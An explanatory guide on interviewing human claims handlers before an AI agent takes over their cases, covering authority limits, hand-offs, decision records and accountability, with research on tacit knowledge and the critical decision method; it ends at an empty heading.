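# Interviewing the person who decides now, before an AI agent takes over the cases: authority limits, hand-offs, records and accountability

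## What the interview is meant to find out

Many organisations employ case handlers to decide matters such as whether a shop refunds a customer, an insurer pays a claim or a town grants a permit. Some of these organisations now want to give part of this work to an AI agent, which is software built on a language model that can take actions in other systems, such as paying a claim, as well as produce text. Before the agent starts work, somebody has to settle what it may decide and what it must leave to people. The current case handler often knows most about this, and the direct way to learn what they know is to interview them.

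The interview covers authority, hand-offs, records and accountability. Authority is the right to decide a case without asking anyone else. It nearly always has an authority limit, such as a sum of money or a type of case that the handler may not settle alone. A hand-off, which many offices call an escalation, passes a case to someone with more authority, knowledge or time. A decision record is whatever the organisation keeps to show who decided what, on which facts and why. Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. The findings on all four go into a boundary specification, which sets what the agent may do alone, when it must stop, what it must record and who is accountable for it.

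In an invented example, a woman at a home insurer decides 20 water-damage claims a day, such as burst pipes, leaking roofs and washing machines that leak through a neighbour's ceiling. Her employer plans to replace her on the routine claims with an AI agent that will decide 600 a day.

### Why the claims manual will not do

Several field studies of people at work suggest that it would go badly if the invented insurer skipped the interview to save time and loaded its existing claims manual into the agent.

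Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied offices of roughly this kind. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), she argued that designers of office systems recognised how central procedures were but tended to ignore the work of carrying them out. Her evidence was a long exchange about a purchase order in an accounting office, which AcaWiki's *Office procedure as practical action* summarises. Two years later, in *Plans and Situated Actions*, she gave the general reason. A plan, she wrote, is less like a model of the action than like a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it too, but nobody can work out from the map alone how to match it to the ground. A plan likewise leaves out detail on the assumption that whoever carries it out can look around and see what the words refer to.

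A line in the insurer's manual might limit cover to sudden escapes of water and exclude slow leaks. The handler can recognise a slow leak in a photograph of a skirting board. The manual doesn't explain how, because whoever wrote the line assumed its readers would already know. They weren't writing for an AI agent, which has only that line and whatever files its builders let it open.

Julian Orr, Suchman's colleague at the same centre, studied the technicians who repaired Xerox's photocopiers. The company's official view was that a technician only needed to be able to read and use hand tools, because the service documentation would direct everything else. *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992) reports that managers and researchers who met in Denver to discuss the service work thought instead that the technicians had been better at doing the job than the corporation had been at telling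 them how to do it.

Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells a case from Orr's book that shows what was missing from the documentation. Xerox had fitted one of its copiers with an improved circuit board. On the old board, a short circuit in a dicorotron (one of four parts that manage the electrical fields used in copying) burned the board out. The new board survived the short, but the machine crashed and displayed the error code E053. The manual's entry for E053 listed components to replace, but not the dicorotron. If a technician ran the machine to failure often enough, a second code occasionally appeared, and its entry led straight to the faulty part. Two technicians spent four hours finding this out. One of them then told the story to his colleagues, which was how the knowledge spread. The manual entries stayed the same, but the technicians had learned to use one to interpret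 the other.

The official paperwork could also hide the gap. Managers equated good service with uniform service, and uniform service with following the manual, so one technician kept his copy free of notes for the quality inspectors and carried a separate cheat sheet of tips for difficult faults. Anyone who checked the manual and the company's measures of the work (calls taken, calls closed, time spent, parts used) would have concluded that the procedure was working as written. An insurer that studies only its manual and its totals of closed claims could make the same mistake.

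Brown and Duguid (1991) wrote in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* that the ways people work usually differ fundamentally from the descriptions in manuals, training programmes, organisational charts and job descriptions, and that organisations still rely on those descriptions when they try to understand or improve the work.

"Fundamentally" may be too strong for a claims office. Brown and Duguid relied on Orr's study, so the two are not independent findings, and nearly all of this research came from one company's laboratory. Copiers also developed new faults faster than anyone could revise a manual, and Xerox had written that manual for less skilled staff than it employed. A claims manual that lawyers and regulators read may be closer to practice. Suchman's study of an accounting office gives some reason to expect a gap in paperwork too, but the interviewer has to find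 out how wide it is at a particular insurer. The manual still has value despite any gap. In a passage Schmidt quotes, Suchman and Eleanor Wynn say that they do not mean to criticise procedures. They were pointing out that people also have to work to fit a procedure to the case in hand, and the interviewer wants to learn about that work.

### An old difficulty, and what is new about it

Builders of expert systems met the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system was a program that reasoned from a specialist's rules, usually written as "if this, then that". MYCIN advised on medical cases and PROSPECTOR on mineral exploration. Writing software to chain the rules together proved easier than getting the rules from the specialists, which was slow, uncertain work that became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *Eliciting and Representing the Knowledge of Experts* (Hoffman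 and Lintern, 2006) lists an article from as early as 1988 with a title about whether the bottleneck was due for reassessment. Hoffman and Lintern call the process of drawing out what someone knows "knowledge elicitation", and they find it well before computers, in the interviews and workshop visits behind Diderot's *Encyclopédie*.

Xerox ran into the bottleneck with its copier technicians. Its researchers spent years on an expert system to help with diagnosis and showed it to some technicians in 1991. As Brand tells it, the technicians found it ingenious but not very useful, because it covered only the common faults they could all already fix. In *Communal knowledge sharing*, Whalen and Bobrow (2011) describe what the builders learned, which was that the technicians didn't need a system for problems that were already documented and wanted help where no standard solution seemed to apply.

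The researchers then built a shared database called Eureka, in which technicians wrote short tips for one another describing a problem, its cause and its solution. In an early French trial, 40 technicians with Eureka had roughly 10 per cent lower parts costs and service times after two months than 40 similar technicians without it. The trial was small and short, and the people reading the tips were also technicians, who could tell when a tip did not suit the machine in front of them. Even so, the result is encouraging for interviewers because it suggests that practitioners who start from a particular fault they have met can describe a useful part of what a manual lacks.

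Two things have changed since the expert systems. The first is that an agent can follow prose, so a builder no longer has to turn every piece of advice into a formal rule. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2026) describes building an agent at Siemens to draw charts of engineering simulations. The researchers interviewed two experts for 60 to 90 minutes each. They put clear if-then advice into program code and advice that called for judgement into the language model's written instructions. The resulting agent's output averaged 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.85 for a version that could look up documents but lacked the experts' guidance.

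That is a good result from two conversations, but the conditions were favorable. The Siemens experts readily stated their rules, which many people cannot do for their own decisions, and an engineer who gets a bad chart can ask for another.

The second change is that an agent acts. MYCIN gave its advice to a doctor, who could look at the patient and disregard a foolish answer. When an agent pays or refuses a claim itself, no person checks the decision unless the designers add one. This changes what the builders most need to learn from the expert. In *4D-ARE*, a proposal from the Chinese technology company Tencent for specifying such agents, Yu and Zhao (2026) point out that older methods for specifying software treated obstacles as exceptions to a plan. They argue that agents built on language models behave less predictably and so need statements of what they must not do as primary constraints.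 They describe their evidence, a pilot at a bank, as preliminary. The argument does not depend much on the pilot, though, because anyone who gives software the power to spend money has to specify the limits of that power.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that the agent gets the procedure, while the organisation also relies on exceptions, judgements people make on the spot and the memory of what went wrong before. In their example, a service policy requires staff to show empathy to an upset customer before discussing a solution. Experienced staff have met the customer who wants to know the refund amount and grows angrier with each expression of sympathy. If nobody has written that case down, the agent has to guess that it exists. The paper is conceptual and its example is an illustration rather than a finding, but the problem is the same one Orr saw in the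 copier manual.

Gaps in the manual do more harm at higher volume. The hypothetical claims handler processes 20 claims a day and fills the gaps as she goes, probably without noticing. An agent that applies the same manual as written to 600 claims will leave each gap unfilled in every claim the gap affects, until somebody outside the process spots the pattern.

### What the interviewer has to bring back

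Authority limits come first, because they cap the damage that anything else can cause. The interviewer needs to ask how far the handler may go alone, covering both the written limit in the organisation's documents and the limit she observes in practice, since the two may differ. The answer goes into the boundary specification as a number or a class of case beyond which the agent may not decide.

The interview should also find out which claims she passes on even though she could settle them within her limit, who gets them, and what she notices that makes her stop. Each answer should become an escalation trigger, a stated condition under which the agent must hand the case to a person. Li and Zhao observe that an instruction to send complex cases to a human leaves "complex" undefined. They prefer a trigger that names the missing fact, such as handing the case over when it is unclear what the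 customer needs. A catch-all rule can also do harm. Xerox technicians were supposed to replace the machine when the diagnosis in the manual ran out, and the company's researchers believed that technicians who obeyed this rule would have driven the customers away. An agent that hands off every claim with an odd feature would overload the remaining staff with work they had expected it to take over.

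The interviewer asks what the handler records about each decision and who reads it, such as the customer, an auditor or the colleague who picks up the complaint. Her note on a refused claim may be only half a line long, because a colleague who wants the full reason can ask her. Once an agent makes the decision, colleagues can no longer do that, so the full reason has to be in the file. The specification then lists what the agent must store with each decision, and for which reader.

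Accountability is the easiest item for a project team to overlook, because at present it comes with the handler. She made the decision, her manager supports her, and people know where to complain. Software cannot bear the consequences of a wrong refusal, so the specification has to name a person or body to bear them before the agent decides its first claim. The handler can say who currently answers for her 20 claims, but her employer has to decide who will answer for the agent's 600.

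## What people cannot say about their decisions, and what they prefer not to say

The handler can answer some of these questions at once, but she will answer others with something like "you just know". She may recognise a slow leak without being able to explain how. Or she may be able to explain her decision but prefer not to, perhaps because on a busy Friday she pays the doubtful claims to clear the queue.

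An interviewer needs to distinguish people who cannot explain their decisions from people who prefer not to, because they need different remedies. Someone who has never put her knowledge into words needs another way to show it, and a promise of confidentiality will not help her. If someone believes she will lose her job by answering fully, cleverer questions will help little and may make her more guarded.

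### Knowing more than one can tell

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that most people can pick out someone they know from a crowd of thousands but can't say how they recognize the face.

Polanyi noted, however, that police forces had begun to show witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and that a witness who could not describe a face could often assemble it from the pictures. So people can express some of what they can't tell if somebody gives them a better way to do it. The witness still couldn't explain how she matched the nose she remembered to the one in the picture, and Polanyi thought that something would always be left unexplained in this way. The invented claims handler might likewise be unable to define a slow leak but able to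 sort 30 photographs of damp skirting boards in a few minutes.

Polanyi was concerned with what people leave out. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson suggested that people may also give wrong reasons in good faith. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left, so position mattered. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

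In another experiment, closer to office work, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had students read a woman's job application file and rate her on several qualities. The researchers varied details in the file, such as her academic record, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The students then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Their answers bore little relation to the real effects, except for ratings of her intelligence, where most people share a clear idea of what counts as evidence. Other people, who knew only what sort of details the file contained, gave much the same answers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an outsider would, without noticing that they are doing so.

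The interviewer can use this as a check. If a sensible person from the accounts department could have guessed the handler's reasons for doubting a claim, the interviewer may not have found out what she does. The exception for intelligence suggests that where the insurer has an explicit rule and the handler applies it, her account of her reasons is probably sound.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought psychologists were drawing too broad a lesson from such results. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to during a task, or were attending to a moment ago. Reports become unreliable when people are asked about something they never attended to, have forgotten or can only infer. Many of Nisbett and Wilson's examples relied on questions of this kind. The shoppers had never attended to the position of the stockings, so they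 had no memory of it, and asking why they chose as they did invited them to make up a theory.

On this view, the interviewer should trust what the handler says she looked at on a claim she settled ten minutes ago more than her account of how she usually spots fraud. But Ericsson and Simon also accepted that, with practice, people stop noticing the steps they take. A beginner goes through the steps one by one and could list them, while someone with ten years in the job sees the photograph and has the answer. Their reply therefore supports relying on much of what the handler reports about a fresh case, but less on what she says about the recognition that makes her good at the job.

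### How much experts leave out

Surgery is a good place to count omissions because researchers can list the steps of an operation. For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues interviewed ten trauma surgeons about an emergency procedure for inserting a shunt in the thigh. A shunt is a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged artery. The researchers used cognitive task analysis with one surgeon, picked at random. This is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, judgements and goals behind skilled work. Of the other nine surgeons, four described the procedure from memory and five did so with visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them.

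The surgeons who had no help left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. A structured interview gave a description about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than the others, but there was only one such interview, so part of the difference may be due to that surgeon. The instruments also helped the surgeons who had them, which fits Polanyi's point about giving people a better means of expression.

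*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) breaks the omissions down by type. The researchers filmed three experts at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. With the help of three more surgeons, they drew up a full list of 46 steps and compared it with transcripts of the teaching. On average, the experts left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. The experts explained how to carry out an action only 13 per cent of the time.

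In interviews, the same three experts then described an average of 44 per cent of the steps without prompting. With the prompts of cognitive task analysis, a method designed for this problem, they described 66 per cent, still omitting about a third. The next section covers some interview techniques that reduce omissions, but even the best of them is unlikely to get everything from one person.

Yates, Feldon and Clark later generalised this finding in a course description, where they wrote that experts omit about 70 per cent of their decisions when they describe a complex task. The two surgical studies are too small to support that, and one listed only five decisions. The teaching study also used transcripts, so a step that a surgeon showed his students without mentioning it may have counted as an omission. Both studies concerned emergency procedures that surgeons do largely with their hands.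 A claims handler works with documents and writes letters, so she may be able to describe more of what she does.

Even so, an insurer should take the pattern seriously, because the surgeons in the teaching study omitted a larger share of the decisions than of the actions, and a boundary specification depends on the decisions. In *Implications of research on expertise for curriculum and pedagogy*, Feldon (2007) reviewed the evidence on teaching materials that experts had produced from memory and found errors as well as gaps.

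### Working from decisions instead of explanations

If explanations are this incomplete, an organisation could try to learn from the decisions themselves. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with maths tutors in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used 700 real online conversations with children in the first to fifth grades, each ending with a mistake by the child. The researchers who collected the conversations had also asked expert tutors to write the reply they would have given. Those same researchers had interviewed four experts, using cognitive task analysis, and turned the results into a three-step guide to answering a mistake.

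Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with the experts' replies, and told it to extract the experts' thinking, and it produced its own guide. For comparison, they had it write two more guides, one without seeing any conversations and one from the conversations but limited to three steps, like the guide from the interviews.

They tested the guides twice. In the first test, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes with one of the guides or none in its instructions. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored maths read one of the guides or none, then replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were, and also scored its own for how human they sounded.

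| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guide | Novices' replies: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| From interviews with four experts | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| By GPT-4o, without the conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| By GPT-4o, from the conversations | 0.716 | −0.088 |
| By GPT-4o, from the conversations, in three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |

The guide from the conversations beat the guide from the interviews by 0.246 points in the first test. In the second, it brought the novices 0.517 points closer to the experts, and the two groups' scores were no longer statistically distinguishable. GPT-4o did no better than the interviews when it had no conversations to work from, so the experts' recorded replies seem to have made the difference. With only one to three conversations, the results were poor and unstable, and after a certain number, more conversations added little.

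Most of the conversation guide's advantage was in tone, so the result counts less against interviewing than it seems to. In the first test, replies written with the conversation guide scored 0.448 points higher for caring than those written with the interview guide, but only 0.170 higher for usefulness, which fell just short of statistical significance. Among the novices, the advantage in caring was 0.818, and there was no significant difference in usefulness. The conversation guide's instruction to start by acknowledging the child's effort was easy to follow, and about 60 per cent of the replies written with that guide opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". The interview guide included encouragement only as one option in a list of ten.

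Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o two sets of general teaching tips from university websites, and its replies scored about as well overall as they had with the conversation guide, which makes the overall scores look even less impressive. Replies written with the guide did score higher on usefulness than those written with either set of tips, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, so GPT-4o had apparently learned something about teaching maths from the experts' replies, though not clearly more than the interviewers had.

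GPT-4o also wrote the guides, used them and marked the results. To check this, Cho and colleagues had another company's model re-mark the replies and two newer models repeat the whole first test, and the main findings largely held. They also had eight experienced human tutors rate 40 of the replies. The tutors' ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a rank correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54), which matters more here. With an older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the interview guide did better.

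The comparison also used only one write-up of four interviews. GPT-4o's guide got slightly worse when it had to fit into three steps, so the format may have held the experts back as much as their inability to explain themselves. A longer, more concrete write-up of the same interviews might have done better.

It makes sense for the invented insurer to use both. A language model could read several thousand of the handler's settled claims and draft the rules she seems to follow. She could then correct the draft, which is easier than writing the rules from scratch. But a claim file may hold only a payment and half a line of reasons, while a tutor's reply is recorded in full. The model would have no record of the phone call in which the customer changed his story about when the leak began. It would also pick up any bad habits the handler has. Even if the agent wrote friendlier letters, that would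 not help a customer whose claim it had wrongly refused.

### An hour of general questions

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested interviews more directly and got a worse result. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. Each interview had ten open questions about the person's life and character, then three to five follow-up questions based on the answers. Each person then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas that had no correct answer and required trading one value or obligation against another. Another model, GPT-5, read the interviews and tried to predict each person's choices.

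GPT-5 scored 0.400 with the full interview, where 1 would mean that it got every answer right, and 0.392 when it knew nothing about the person. Guessing whatever most of the other participants had chosen scored 0.407. The sample was small, but the results rule out the interview improving the score by more than about three percentage points. Tailoring the follow-up questions to the person did not help either. Among the 26 participants for whom a comparison was possible, GPT-5 scored 0.402 with the tailored questions and 0.394 with four fixed questions that everyone got.

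Su and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. They had Claude Opus 5.5, a model from a different company, check for each of 453 wrong predictions whether anything in the interview pointed to the person's actual choice over the alternatives. It found nothing in 85 per cent of cases, so GPT-5 had rarely overlooked or misread evidence. In most of these cases, the person had said something related, but it was too general to show which option they would choose.

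Claude Opus 5.5 separately read the interviews without knowing what anyone had chosen. It found relevant material for about half of the 782 combinations of person and question. In only nine combinations, the person explicitly discussed the kind of situation in the question. When there was relevant material, the option it supported matched the person's choice 35 per cent of the time, while the majority answer was right 48 per cent of the time. The follow-up questions did, however, help GPT-5 guess people's personality types. Su and colleagues conclude that interviews of this kind reveal traits but not the rules by which a person decides.

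No human checked the two audits, although a second model from another family gave largely the same results. A bigger limitation is that much of this doesn't apply to a claims handler. The participants talked about their lives, and the researchers then tested them on dilemmas they may never have faced. The handler decides similar claims every day under a written policy and learns of some of her mistakes through complaints, and the interviewer will ask her about the kind of claims she decides. She has a settled way of deciding them, which the participants may never have had for their dilemmas.

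The warning about the kind of question does apply. If the interviewer asks what sort of decision-maker she is, she might say that she is careful and gives people the benefit of the doubt. That may be true, but nobody could predict from it whether she would pay for a ceiling that came down three weeks after the customer first noticed a stain. Su and colleagues suggest asking about past behaviour in situations that closely resemble the decisions to be predicted, but they haven't shown that this works. Their four fixed questions were partly of this kind and did not improve the predictions, so they think the questions would have to match the decisions more closely.

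They also found that knowing the answer can bias whoever reads the notes afterwards. When Claude Opus 5.5 knew how a person had answered, it found supporting evidence for 63 per cent of a sample of correct predictions but only 15 per cent of the wrong ones. There was no such gap when it did not know. A project team that already knows how a claim ended could likewise read a reason for the outcome into an interview transcript.

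### Reasons to keep quiet

So far the handler has been doing her best, but people also hold back on purpose or don't make the effort, and a Stanford study shows how much this depends on their circumstances. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed a team of AI developers for four years at a large fashion company they call Weave. The developers had no power to make anyone talk to them. The researchers compared two of the team's projects.

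One was a tool to help decide how much of each product to send to about 180 shops. Ten people, known as allocators, made these decisions, and all reported to the same manager. He wrote to each of them, telling them to offer the developers times for an interview. The allocators turned out to be keen. They asked how the project was going and made detailed suggestions, and the company came to use the tool widely.

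In the other project, the same developers used much the same methods to try to build a tool for scheduling shop staff. About 180 store managers, working under 36 district managers, did the scheduling. The developers chose nine to speak to and reached five. On one visit they waited nearly half an hour and then saw only an assistant manager, because the manager was busy with the window display. Different people gave them partial and conflicting accounts, and senior management eventually told them to stop.

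Narayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the company organised the work. Allocation was the allocators' main task and clearly their responsibility, and they all did it in a similar way. Scheduling was a side task for the store managers, and several layers of management were involved. With only two projects at one company, it is hard to say which of these factors mattered most. But the store managers don't seem to have been hiding anything. They had other things to do, and that kind of reluctance is the easiest to fix. An employer can reduce the handler's caseload for the day and have her manager arrange the interview.

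A developer asked one of the allocators how he decided when to override the computer's recommendation. He said, "It's hard to explain," but went straight on to give an example of a shop that he knew would sell a product more slowly than forecast. Someone who volunteers an example like that is probably struggling for words. If the person stops giving examples too, especially when the conversation turns to money or a particular manager, the interviewer should consider whether they would rather not say.

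The claims handler is in much the same position as the allocators, since deciding claims is her job and she has one manager, but she has more to lose. The allocators expected a tool that would help them. One of them said that the company wouldn't need allocators if it had perfect forecasts, but that it didn't have them. The handler's employer has already decided to give the agent her routine claims, so the better she explains them, the sooner it can do without her. Narayanan and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts withheld or obscured what they knew for fear of losing power or being replaced. The consultancy Thoughtworks calls this fear rational in *The missing link in autonomous decision-making*, which is an opinion rather than a finding, but hard to disagree with.

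Even someone with a secure job may have broken a rule and prefer not to say so. Suppose the handler sometimes splits a large repair bill into two payments, so that each falls under her authority limit and the family can get their kitchen back before her manager returns from holiday. The insurer needs to know this, because it suggests that the written limit is too low or that nobody covers for the manager. But she has good reason to keep quiet. Her manager may know about it and be grateful, in which case an honest answer would get them both into trouble.

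Such workarounds can stay hidden for years because they work. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson studied nurses at nine hospitals in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003). When supplies or information were missing, the nurses usually found a way to look after the patient, but seldom told anyone who could have dealt with the cause. A favour that one handler quietly does for a few families becomes company policy once somebody writes it into an AI agent's instructions, so the interviewer can't simply pass it on as a useful trick.

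The interviewer will also want to hear about plain mistakes, because claims that went wrong show where a rule stops working. Li and Zhao want organisations to collect such failures to help AI systems, but recognise that this could be self-defeating, because people will become less willing to talk about the next failure if the last one stays on file with someone's name attached.

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical paper, that employees in many organisations come to share a belief that speaking up about problems is pointless or dangerous. They traced this belief partly to managers who fear criticism and tend to assume that staff are self-interested. Their argument helps to explain why a friendly interviewer may learn nothing useful in an hour from a handler who has seen what happened to colleagues who complained.

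When people keep quiet about mistakes, error figures can mislead. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson compared drug errors across eight hospital units and expected the better-run teams to have fewer. They had more on record, probably because their nurses felt able to report errors while nurses elsewhere kept quiet. She later studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and used the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can take personal risks, such as admitting a mistake. Teams with more of it were more likely to ask for help and discuss their errors.

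The insurer should worry more about an interview in which the handler reports no mistakes and no bent rules than about one in which the handler reports many, because anyone who decides 20 claims a day will have got some wrong.

### What the interviewer can promise

An interviewer can address reluctance by reducing the risk a handler takes in speaking frankly, and by being honest about the risk that remains. Su and colleagues' treatment of their participants is a reasonable model, even though they were doing research and had no plans to automate anyone's job. They told people what the study was for, what they would collect and how they would use it, and that anyone could withdraw. Before releasing the interviews, they set out to remove names, employers, places and dates. They also went back to the first-round participants for permission to publish.

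The interviewer at the invented insurer can start by saying that the company plans to give routine claims to an AI agent, and that the interview will help decide what the agent may do and when it must stop. She can't promise that the handler's job is safe, because somebody else will decide that. If the company hasn't made up its mind, she should say so. Thoughtworks advises companies to present agents as "eager interns" who learn from the experts, rather than as replacements for staff. That might be fair at a company that intends to keep everyone, but at this insurer it would be a lie, and the other handlers would hear about it before their own interviews.

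If the handler expects to stay in the department, she has a reason to want the agent's limits set properly, because she will have to deal with the claims it hands over and the complaints about the ones it gets wrong. This is the one appeal to her own interest that the company can honestly make. If she doesn't expect to stay, it won't apply to her, and the company could instead pay her for the extra work or settle her future before asking for her help.

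The interviewer should also be able to tell the handler what will happen to the notes, and most importantly that nobody will use them to assess the handler's performance or discipline her for past workarounds. The interviewer can't promise this alone, so the company needs to commit to it in writing before the first interview. The commitment should bind the handler's manager as well as the project team. If the company refuses, its staff are likely to be less candid.

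Interviewers often cannot provide anonymity, even though it is easy to promise. If six people handle water-damage claims, the interviewer can combine their answers and leave out details that would identify any one of them. If only one person does, removing her name from the notes doesn't protect her, because everyone in the building knows whose job it is. The interviewer should tell her this and offer a more limited protection, such as keeping the full notes to two named people and putting only the resulting rules into the specification. The specification should include what needed to be checked, such as when the customer first noticed the stain, but it rarely has to say who made the mistake.

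The interviewer also cannot promise complete secrecy. If the handler describes fraud, or something that endangers a customer, the interviewer may have to report it. A court or regulator may be able to demand the notes. The interviewer should explain this before the questions begin, so that the handler can decide what to talk about and has no reason to feel tricked later.

Finally, the handler can read the notes before anyone else does, correct them and take things out. This protects her and improves the notes, because she will spot a rule that the interviewer has stated too broadly. But she can't veto the specification, and the interviewer should not let her think she can. The company may set a lower limit than the one she works to, or forbid the agent to do something she has done for years.

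If she removes something, the interviewer can ask whether he or she may at least record in the notes that there is a topic she preferred not to discuss. The builders can then have the agent hand over claims of that kind until somebody has looked into them. Without that note, they would probably assume there was nothing to find and trust the specification too much.

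## Interviewing about real cases, step by step

The claims handler will probably leave out less if the interviewer asks about a particular claim instead of her work in general. Asked about last week's claim for a kitchen ceiling, she can try to recall what was in the photographs, whom she rang and what changed her mind. The interviewer can later work out the rule she followed.

Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, say the two most widely used methods of this kind are the critical decision method and applied cognitive task analysis. In the critical decision method, the interviewer goes over one past case several times. Applied cognitive task analysis is a set of shorter interviews, which its developers designed for people who don't interview experts for a living.

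### Whom to interview, and about which cases

The insurer should interview at least three people: the handler, a second handler who decides the same kind of claim, and the person who receives the claims the first handler passes on. Interviewing the second handler will show which of the first handler's habits are hers alone. The person who receives her claims will know which ones she should have passed on sooner and which she didn't need to pass on. It's best to see them separately, so that nobody adjusts an answer to suit a colleague. Brown and colleagues cite guidelines that set three to five experts as the minimum. Where only one person does the job, the interviewer could add her predecessor or whoever covers her holidays.

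Seniority is an unreliable guide to which handler to interview. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, warn that rank and years of service don't always match performance, that the best people may be too busy to take part, and that some of them dislike talking. They consider one person more expert than another if she takes account of everything the other does and something more. The interviewer can ask each handler whom they would go to with an odd claim. The answers are only a starting point, because Klein and MacGregor also doubt that informal rankings reveal much about how people deal with real problems.

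They looked for errors and for incidents in which someone with less experience might have failed. They preferred incidents from the previous three months, though they found that memories often remained good for a year or more. But many of their interviewees commanded crews at fires, where lives were sometimes at stake. A claims handler who decides 20 claims a day decides about 1,300 in three months, and claims for damp ceilings look much alike. Her cases should come from the last week or two, and she should have the file in front of her during the interview.

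She also shouldn't choose all the cases herself. Klein and MacGregor noticed that people liked telling the stories they were proudest of, which improves the mood of the interview but biases the sample. For the invented insurer, a reasonable set is three claims she found hard, three that went wrong (for example, a complaint succeeded or she would now decide differently) and two routine ones that the interviewer draws at random. The routine claims are partly for contrast, since she may find it easier to say what was odd about a claim when she can compare it with an ordinary one. They are also the kind of claim the agent will handle. The critical decision method grew out of an interest in rare, difficult problems, and an insurer that used it only on those would learn mostly about work it doesn't plan to automate.

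### The critical decision method

*Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) presents the method as a way to study work with high time pressure, a lot of information and changing conditions. The method adapts John Flanagan's 1954 critical incident technique by adding questions about what the expert noticed and how they understood it.

The method rests on a theory of how experienced people decide. Klein and MacGregor argue that a fire officer seldom compares several options. He recognises the kind of fire, which brings to mind a goal, dangers to watch for and a typical response. He looks for another response only if he can see that the first won't work. If an interviewer asks an experienced person which options he weighed, he may list options he didn't consider at the time.

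In one of their accounts, a fire chief reached a burning tanker that had overturned on a motorway ramp and was relieved to see that the tank had ruptured along its length. He said the danger of an explosion would have been greater if it had split in half. He had never dealt with a tanker fire before, so a general question about how he handles them would have brought out none of this.

Klein and MacGregor's interview guide allows about two hours. Brown and colleagues divide the interview into four passes, or "sweeps", over the same story.

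First, the interviewer and the handler agree on a case in which she made the decision herself and her decision affected the outcome. She tells it from start to finish while the interviewer takes notes and speaks only to bring her back if she strays. Klein and MacGregor found that this made people more cooperative, because the interviewer came across as a listener and not an interrogator. When she has finished, the interviewer asks whether anything relevant happened before the claim reached her or after she closed it, such as an earlier claim at the same address or a complaint a month later. The output is a one-page story in her own words.

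The interviewer then tells the story back and asks her to correct it. It helps to say first that the notes probably contain mistakes, since people are readier to correct someone who expects it. Together they draw a timeline and mark each point where she learned something or could have acted differently. Sticky notes are useful for this because she can move them when she remembers that the phone call came before the photographs. In a study Brown and colleagues describe, an interviewer asked emergency commanders to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and pick the key scenes.

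The timeline is also the best protection against hindsight. Klein and MacGregor's record form had a code for any fact the officer didn't know at the time, with a note of when it became available. Claims files need the same marking, because a plumber's report that arrived on Thursday sits in the same folder as Tuesday's decision and looks like a reason for it.

The third pass takes most of the time. At each marked point, the interviewer asks what she was trying to achieve, what she saw or heard, where that information came from and how sure of it she was. Other useful questions are "What would you have liked to know?", "Did it remind you of an earlier claim?" and "What else could someone have done here?" The interviewer doesn't need to ask every question at every point. Klein and MacGregor concentrated on the moments when new information changed the expert's understanding of the situation,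 and a claims interviewer should slow down at those moments too.

This pass produces a list of cues and what each one meant to her. Klein and MacGregor's group interviewed paramedics and listed the signs by which the paramedics recognised heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared. The list became the basis for a training video. The group reported that cues were hardest to obtain for decisions people made by instant recognition, and easier where people had had time to deliberate. That is mildly encouraging for claims work, because the handler can usually look at a photograph more than once.

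Finally, the interviewer asks "what if" questions. In a hospital study that Brown and colleagues describe, doctors answered three such questions about a difficult referral to intensive care: how a novice might have behaved, what they would do differently with hindsight, and what advice they would give someone facing a similar case. Klein and MacGregor liked to ask what might have happened if the expert had not acted, because the answer showed what the expert had been expecting. For an AI agent, the most useful version changes one fact and keeps the rest, since that shows where her decision would change. These answers need more checking than the others, because she is predicting what she would have done about an imaginary ceiling rather than remembering what she did about the real one.

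The stories are worth keeping whole, alongside the lists and timelines. Klein and MacGregor gave short case studies of data analysts' work to a sponsor that was thinking of building an expert system. Once the sponsor understood the work better, it abandoned the project.

### One claim in ten questions

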